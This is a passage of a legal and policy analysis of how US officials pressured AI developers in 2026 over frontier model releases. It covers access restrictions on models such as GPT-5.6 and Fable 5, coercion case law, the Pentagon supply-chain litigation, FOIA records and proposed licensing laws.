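| Mythos 5 | Withdrawn on 12 June | 14 | Commerce Department | Government letter |
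| GPT-5.6 | About 20 companies from 26 June | 13 | White House offices | Confirmed by OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | Vetted customers from 3 September | About 7 | Nobody | None |
| Gemini 4 Argon | None | 0 | Nobody | None |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Selected defenders from 28 October | 13 | Nobody | None |

The longest restriction began without any known request, and Carbon's lasted as long as GPT-5.6's. How long a restriction lasted is therefore a poor measure of how much pressure the developer was under.

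### Four tests for a government cause

Better evidence comes from asking what the developer would have done without the request. Four comparisons help:

- Timing: a request cannot have caused a change that came before it, although a developer may have guessed what officials would want.
- Earlier plans: if the developer was already preparing a change, the request explains only the difference between the plan and the result.
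- Rivals: if companies that nobody asked did the same thing, the request was probably not decisive.
- The end of the pressure: a developer that quickly goes back to its old conduct was probably acting under pressure, as the steel companies were when they held down prices for Kennedy. One that keeps the change may have had reasons of its own, or may expect officials to return.

The comparison with rivals became less reliable after 12 June. The day after the letter, Axios quoted a person familiar with the matter as saying, "Companies will not screw with the White House." If that is right, developers that received no request may have changed their plans too, and comparing them with OpenAI would understate the effect of pressure. A comparison of what companies did before June is more reliable.

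The Mythos Preview case offers little evidence that government pressure led developers to restrict access. Anthropic limited access to the model three weeks before the first reported objection from officials, and OpenAI had started its own access tiers in February. At most, the objection delayed giving more users access to Mythos Preview, and a shortage of computing power may have caused some of that delay.

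Fear of misuse could well explain why Anthropic first limited access to Mythos Preview, because the company released a public version once it thought the safeguards were ready. Marketing could also explain it. Organisations spent two months lobbying for access, which was excellent publicity for a company preparing to sell shares. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said that Fable 5's hidden limits had strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as hype to justify monopoly. Either motive would have led to nearly the same behaviour, so the launch does not show which mattered more, but Anthropic could have acted on either without a request from Washington.

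Government pressure explains the withdrawal of Fable 5 much more clearly. Anthropic withdrew the model within hours of the letter, three days after putting it on sale, and brought it back the day after the government lifted the order. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which could find the same flaws, stayed on the market, and an official told Axios that the administration did not see other models as national security threats. Marketing is an unlikely explanation, because the withdrawal took a new product away from paying customers. Computing power may have been scarce, since Anthropic limited how much subscribers could use Fable 5 when it returned, but the company could have rationed the model without withdrawing it.

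However, a formal order caused the withdrawal, and the informal request earlier that day had failed to get the model taken down. The retrained classifier is better evidence of what informal pressure achieved, because the letter demanded a licence and did not mention classifiers. Anthropic kept the new classifier after the order ended, perhaps because it worried that removing it would bring another letter.

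GPT-5.6 is the hardest case because the government's request was not the only reason to start slowly. OpenAI also wanted to use the preview to test whether its stricter safeguards interfered with legitimate work. The four private firms that started testing on 3 June continued for more than a month, so they were still testing a week after the preview began. OpenAI might not have wanted a general release on 26 June even without the government's request.

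The request better explains who got the model. In April OpenAI had said it wanted "clear, objective criteria" for access, to avoid deciding arbitrarily who could use its tools. Its own programme already included hundreds of teams. In June it accepted a list of about 20 companies, which the government approved one by one. When it launched GPT-6 Astra in September, with no known request, it again gave its vetted customers access first. Without the White House's request, OpenAI would probably have given a much larger group early access to GPT-5.6, perhaps for about a week.

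A shortage of computing power is a poor explanation for the preview, because OpenAI also held back Luna, the smallest and cheapest version, which costs a fifth as much to use as Sol. Marketing is also a poor explanation, since OpenAI complained publicly about the restriction. Fear of lawsuits is harder to rule out. If someone used GPT-5.6 in an attack and the victims sued, OpenAI could point out that the government had tested the model first. That would be a reason to cooperate even without any threat from the Commerce Department, but OpenAI has not mentioned it, and fear of lawsuits would not explain why the company needed approval for each customer.

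## What courts and disclosure laws can do

OpenAI complained publicly about the limits on GPT-5.6, but nobody has reported that it considered suing. If it had sued, a court would have had to decide whether officials had persuaded the company or coerced it. American officials may criticise a company and ask it to change course, because the government can argue for its views. But the First Amendment, which protects free speech, bars them from using threats to suppress speech that they could not lawfully ban. Three Supreme Court cases show roughly where persuasion becomes coercion.

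### From paperbacks to insurance

In the late 1950s a Rhode Island commission on youth morality began sending lists of "objectionable" books to Max Silverstein & Sons, a wholesale paperback distributor. The commission could not ban books or fine anyone, but it reminded the distributor that it could recommend prosecutions, and a police officer usually visited afterwards to ask what the firm had done. The firm withdrew the books. Four publishers sued, and in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963) the Supreme Court ruled for them, holding that the distributor had not complied voluntarily because people do not lightly disregard officials' "thinly veiled threats" of prosecution. The Court also held that the publishers could sue even though the commission had written only to their distributor.

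*NRA v. Vullo* (2024) concerned Maria Vullo, who ran the New York department that licenses and fines insurers. The National Rifle Association (NRA), which campaigns for gun rights, alleged that after a school shooting in 2018 she privately offered to be lenient with the insurance market Lloyd's of London over some violations if it stopped insuring gun groups. She also published letters encouraging insurers and banks to consider the risks of dealing with the NRA. All nine Supreme Court justices agreed that, if the allegations were true, she had unlawfully used her power over insurers to punish the NRA's speech. Despite that ruling, an appeals court held in 2025 that Vullo was immune from paying damages, because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

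The court decided *Murthy v. Missouri* a month after *Vullo*. Two states and five social media users had sued to stop federal officials from pressing platforms to remove posts, including some about COVID-19. By six votes to three, the justices held that the challengers lacked standing, the right to bring a case, so the court did not decide whether the officials had coerced anyone. The platforms had started removing similar posts before officials asked, and often used their own judgement, so the challengers could not show that officials had caused the removals or would cause more.

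### The GPT-5.6 request under the four factors

In *Vullo* the justices discussed four factors that lower courts use to tell coercion from persuasion. The justices treated the factors as guides, and a challenger need not win on all four. The table compares the NRA's allegations with the evidence about GPT-5.6.

| Factor | Vullo and the insurers | The GPT-5.6 request |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | Mild public letters, blunter talk in private | Nobody has published the wording, and accounts of Lutnick's call to Altman differ |
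| Power to punish | Her department could investigate, fine and license insurers | The two White House offices could not, but Lutnick's department could demand an export licence |
| How the company understood it | An insurance broker told the NRA it feared losing its licence | Altman told staff the government was "approving" customers, though OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary |
| Threatened consequences | Leniency for insurers that dropped gun groups | No reported threat, but Lutnick had signed the letter to Anthropic 12 days earlier |

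A challenger's strongest point is the Commerce Department's power to punish. The justices wrote in *Vullo* that people feel less free to refuse an official who has direct authority over them, and OpenAI had just seen the department use its authority on a competitor. Kessler's statement to Congress in July that companies now knew about his bureau's "tools" would also help. He made it after OpenAI had complied, but it suggests that officials saw the connection too.

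The case is weaker on tone and consequences. A polite request from a White House office to test a model that is good at hacking sounds like ordinary government business, and judges tend to defer to officials on national security. A challenger could probably allege enough to survive an early motion to dismiss, which is all the NRA had to do. To win, it would need the wording of the request and the officials' emails, which it could obtain by demanding documents from the government once the case survived that motion.

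### Who would bring the case

OpenAI has the clearest right to sue but little reason to. The restriction ended after 13 days, long before a court could have reached a final judgment. OpenAI could not expect damages, because the Supreme Court has almost eliminated such claims against federal officials, though people can still bring them against state officials such as Vullo. At best, OpenAI would have won an order barring similar future requests from officials who were about to review its next model.

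Its competitors have the same reasons to avoid a fight with the government. Forlini (2026) reported in *Fortune* that on 21 July Google said it had let the government examine its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), from the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, argues that developers know they could face "legal and financial backlash" if they release a model without the government's blessing.

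A customer might be more willing to sue. A security company that OpenAI left out of the preview would be in a similar position to the paperback publishers, since officials had pressured its supplier. It would also have better evidence than the social media users in *Murthy*, because OpenAI confirmed the request and had not expected to limit the first group to about 20 companies. But the company would still have to show that OpenAI would otherwise have let it in, and after 9 July it could buy access.

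### Is a model speech?

The coercion cases protect speech, so a challenger would also have to show that limiting GPT-5.6 restricted somebody's speech. American courts have not settled how far that protection covers AI. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) starts from Daniel Bernstein's 1990s encryption case. The appeals court panel treated his source code as speech because programmers use it to explain ideas to one another. It did not extend this reasoning to object code, which only a computer can follow. By that logic, the algorithms behind a model probably count as speech, but people cannot read ideas in the billions of numbers that make up its weights, so the weights probably do not.

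A model's outputs have a stronger claim to First Amendment protection than its weights do. Mark and Scher think the amendment protects text that a person uses a model to write, just as it protects text the person types, although the model itself has no rights. This matters for GPT-5.6 because OpenAI never released the weights, and the government's request affected who could get answers from the model. The government would reply that it was concerned about working attacks on computers, which nobody has a right to carry out, and that customers could still use GPT-5.5 to write whatever they liked.

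Even if releasing a model is speech, the government can sometimes review it in advance. Lawyers call a rule that stops speech before it happens a prior restraint. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court allowed advance review only if the censor decided quickly and had to go to court to defend a ban. Mark and Scher expect courts to uphold a licensing system for AI models if it has similar safeguards. OpenAI's preview in June had no published deadline and involved no judge, so a court that considered the model speech and the request coercive would have had good reason to object.

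Research papers have much stronger First Amendment protection. To stop a laboratory from publishing one, the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to the public. The amendment is therefore most useful against pressure on publication, but the documented pressure on American AI developers has been about who may use their models.

### The letter of 12 June

The letter that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market was a formal order, so its legality depends on whether export law gave Lutnick the power he used. The deemed export rule applies only when someone releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States, so the argument over it is about what counts as a "release". According to Harvard Law Review, the Commerce Department said in 2016 that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and neither is theoretical or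 potential access, because the technology itself stays hidden.

Remote use of a model does not fit this definition well. A Canadian engineer in Seattle who asks Fable 5 to check a program receives an answer, but she never sees the weights, the design or the source code. The department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. It is just as hard to argue that Anthropic "sent" the model to a customer in Paris when the weights stayed on its servers. The letter's legal basis was stronger for Anthropic's foreign employees who worked directly with the weights.

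The government's best counterargument relies on distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has warned that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories copied its models' abilities this way. If enough answers can reproduce much of a model, giving access to it starts to look like handing over the technology.

Harvard Law Review answers by comparing distillation to the reverse engineering of ordinary software. The deemed export rule leaves out object code, although an engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. If that possibility does not make sharing object code a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a chat with a model a release. Distillation may be a more practical way to copy a product than reverse engineering, so the comparison does not settle the matter.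 But the distillation theory would justify limits on customers who ask millions of questions much better than it would justify a ban on one engineer who wants help with a broken program.

According to Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, the government could also argue that a single answer is controlled technology if it contains information necessary to develop something the export rules already cover. Anthropic would clearly have released that answer to the user. However, Lutnick's letter required a licence for the models and did not identify any answers or controlled products.

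Anthropic could also have relied on an exception for software that is already widely available to the public, though it would not have covered Mythos 5, which only selected organisations could use. For Fable 5, Anthropic's best argument is that customers never receive the model, which makes it difficult to also say that Anthropic has distributed it widely.

Another company, Legion Legaltech, sued the government in Washington on 23 June, arguing that remote access to a model is not a release under either the export statute or the department's own regulations. It also argued that Fable 5's answers were "informational materials", which a different law protects from some trade restrictions. Seven days later the department withdrew the licence requirement. Government lawyers can now argue that the case is moot, meaning a judge has nothing left to decide. Courts do not always accept this argument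 when officials could easily repeat what they did, and Kessler's remarks in July give Legion Legaltech some evidence that officials might do so.

Congress has also made export orders unusually hard to challenge. The Export Control Reform Act exempts them from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people normally use to argue that an agency acted unreasonably or ignored evidence. A challenger must generally show that the department exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution. Legion Legaltech has a strong argument that the department exceeded its powers with respect to ordinary users. But Anthropic shut down both models on the day it received the letter, and the department can send another letter while that question is unresolved.

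### Two courts on the "supply chain risk" label

Anthropic had to file two suits over the Pentagon's label, because the Pentagon had used two laws and Congress had assigned challenges under one of them to the federal appeals court in Washington. The other case went to Judge Rita Lin in California. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything.

The government's concessions badly damaged its defence. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) records that the Pentagon first argued that Anthropic had secret access to Claude after delivery, then backed away from the claim. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. The whole justification was a four-page memo, written after officials had already taken two of the three measures against the company.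 Judge Lin found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising them, and had denied it a hearing beforehand. She added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

Anthropic lost its D.C. Circuit case over the supply label on Claude on 25 September, by two votes to one. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), from the news site Bot Mutiny, explains that the label rested on a broader 2018 law about the risk that somebody might "manipulate" a product to stop it working. The majority held that Anthropic fitted the definition because it shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version. Its good intentions did not matter because the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why".

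The two courts also disagreed about the Pentagon's motive. Lin thought officials had wanted to make an example of a critic. Calvert (2026), in *Of Free Speech Claims and Supply Chain Risks*, had written that Anthropic claimed it was being punished both for expressing its safety views and for sticking to them. The Washington judges separated the two, accepting that Anthropic's public campaigning was protected speech but finding that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term.

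The rulings can formally coexist, because the Washington court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. In practice, they give officials a safer way to apply pressure. A court may find retaliation if an official writes down that a company has been hostile in the press, as the Pentagon did, but a penalty that cites only a refused contract term is more likely to be upheld. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. CCIA, a technology industry association, makes a similar complaint about uncertainty for contractors in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). The Washington ruling covers only what the Pentagon and its contractors buy, though, so it gives officials no new power over a public launch.

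Neither case is necessarily over. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear its case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. In *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), Axios expected the government to appeal Lin's ruling.

The litigation also shows why interim orders matter. In March, Lin blocked the measures before her, but her final ruling came six months after Hegseth's post. In April, the Washington court refused to suspend the other label, which it said posed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". A smaller developer might not have survived until September.

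### Thirty withheld records

People who cannot sue over a request can still try to find out about it. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records and go to court if the agency refuses. On 7 August 2026 Protect Democracy asked four agencies for records about the secret framework for reviewing AI models. The cyber director's office replied ten days later that it would need more than 20 days because of "limited resources", according to a court filing by Protect Democracy (2026). The group sued on 1 September.

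Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) asks for the framework's text, the names of the participating companies, the terms they accepted and the legal authority for the arrangement, but not for the classified tests and thresholds. It also covers GOLD EAGLE, a software-flaw clearinghouse that the White House launched in July under the same executive order. The group argues that courts "cannot review action they cannot identify", and this obstacle is a large part of why nobody has challenged the framework itself.

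The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the group and the government agreed in September to narrow the request to four kinds of document, but that on 30 October the government refused to release any of them. The group still got its answer quickly, within 84 days. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports that the Education Department took an average of 171 days to process a simple request.

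Protect Democracy's *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026) had demanded a Vaughn index, named after a 1973 court case, in which an agency describes each record it withholds and gives its reasons. The group posted the government's letter and index on its website. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) sets out the contents:

| Withheld records | Pages | Dates in 2026 | Grounds for withholding |
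|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July | National security, a cybersecurity law, internal deliberations and legal advice |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May | Internal deliberations and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI labs identifying trusted partners cleared for early access | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | National security, the cybersecurity law, confidential business information |

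The 28 messages are the best official evidence so far that the government decided who got early access to models. They start on the day Altman told his staff that officials were "approving" customers, and they suggest that the word was accurate. The government also said it had drawn the partners from confidential customer lists submitted by the labs, which fits OpenAI's account that it supplied the names.

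Officials were still clearing partners on 17 September, ten weeks after GPT-5.6 went on general sale and two weeks after OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to vetted customers. Bot Mutiny's account of the index does not link the messages to particular labs or models, so the later messages may concern Anthropic's restricted models, OpenAI's or both. It also omits how many customers officials turned down and whether any lab objected. Officials may not have demanded the lists they cleared, since a lab could have asked for the government's view.

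The government pointed only to the draft order for the framework's legal authority. That draft was written nine days before President Trump signed the final version. Just Security had noticed in June that the order invokes no statute. If officials had found a statute to support the framework, this search would probably have turned it up, although they may have legal advice elsewhere. The index also lists nothing described as terms for joining GOLD EAGLE.

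Some of the grounds for keeping the framework secret look weak. The national security exemption covers only properly classified information, but in August a White House official suggested that the framework was unclassified, defending its secrecy by saying that officials need not "broadcast" unclassified things to everyone. An agency can classify a document after somebody requests it, but a senior official must direct the decision and consider each document separately. If an agency classified the framework now, a judge might ask what had changed since August.

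The exemption for internal deliberations also fits poorly with a finished document that officials had gone through with several companies. In 2013 a federal judge ordered the release of an unclassified presidential directive on foreign aid, partly because the government had already circulated it widely. The government has a stronger case for withholding the messages to AI labs, since they contain customers' names. Even so, it said it could not separate out any part of them for release, which is surprising for 46 pages of mostly emails.

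Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims as of 6 November. A complete victory for Protect Democracy would give small developers the framework's text, but it would not expose every request. FOIA covers agency records, so it cannot disclose a phone call that nobody wrote down. It also does not cover the president's closest advisers, and it would not have revealed David Sacks's call to Trump about the May order.

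### Proposals for a statutory process

Several groups want Congress to replace the informal arrangement with a law. In August, Democratic senator Kirsten Gillibrand called for "clear rules, not constantly changing dictates", Fortune (2026) reported. The proposals differ in how much they would let the public see and the courts review:

- The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced in the Senate in September 2025, would require the Energy Department to test the most powerful models before deployment. The law itself would define which models it covers, partly by the computing power used to train them. The department would send Congress recommendations for permanent oversight, but much of the testing could stay classified. Companies that deployed a model without complying would face fines of at least $1 million a day,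 and a fine is something a court can examine.
- The temporary power that the Center for American Progress favours, with mandatory disclosure and court review, comes closest to the safeguards in the film censorship case.
- The Brennan Center wants Congress to hold hearings, set binding security standards and fund an independent authority to test and perhaps license models. Hearings would put officials' reasons on the record even if no law followed.
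- Senator Ted Cruz's JAWBONE Act takes a different approach, by making it easier to sue officials who press companies to suppress speech. It would help most if officials tried to censor a model's answers or a research paper. It would do less for a customer waiting for access, unless courts decide that access to a model is speech.

Congress has until early January 2027, when its current term ends, to pass the bills already before it. Any that have not passed by then must be reintroduced.

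A serious objection to a statutory process is that it would be slow. Mark and Scher think only Congress can authorise a licensing system, but they doubt that normal rulemaking could keep up with AI. An agency usually has to publish a draft, invite comments and answer them. Google released four models in the time a fast agency might take to read the comments. Congress could write the deadlines and the right to appeal into law and let the agency update its technical tests more quickly.

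The government may also lack the staff for testing. The Brennan Center reports that the civilian cybersecurity agency helping to design the classified tests has lost a third of its workforce. If a law barred developers from releasing models until such an agency had finished its work, the delays could be longer than the ones companies complain about now.

Just Security argues that a mandatory process could entrench the large companies that helped shape the voluntary one. Publishing the criteria would help smaller developers plan, but they would still need lawyers and security staff to apply for a licence.

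A licensing law would also give officials more leverage. An agency that can refuse a licence has the same power to punish that made Vullo's letters persuasive to insurers. To limit this, Congress could require the agency to record its contacts with developers and publish the records after a fixed delay. Companies would probably resist disclosing details of unreleased products, but a delay of a few months would remove most of that concern because the industry replaces its models so quickly.
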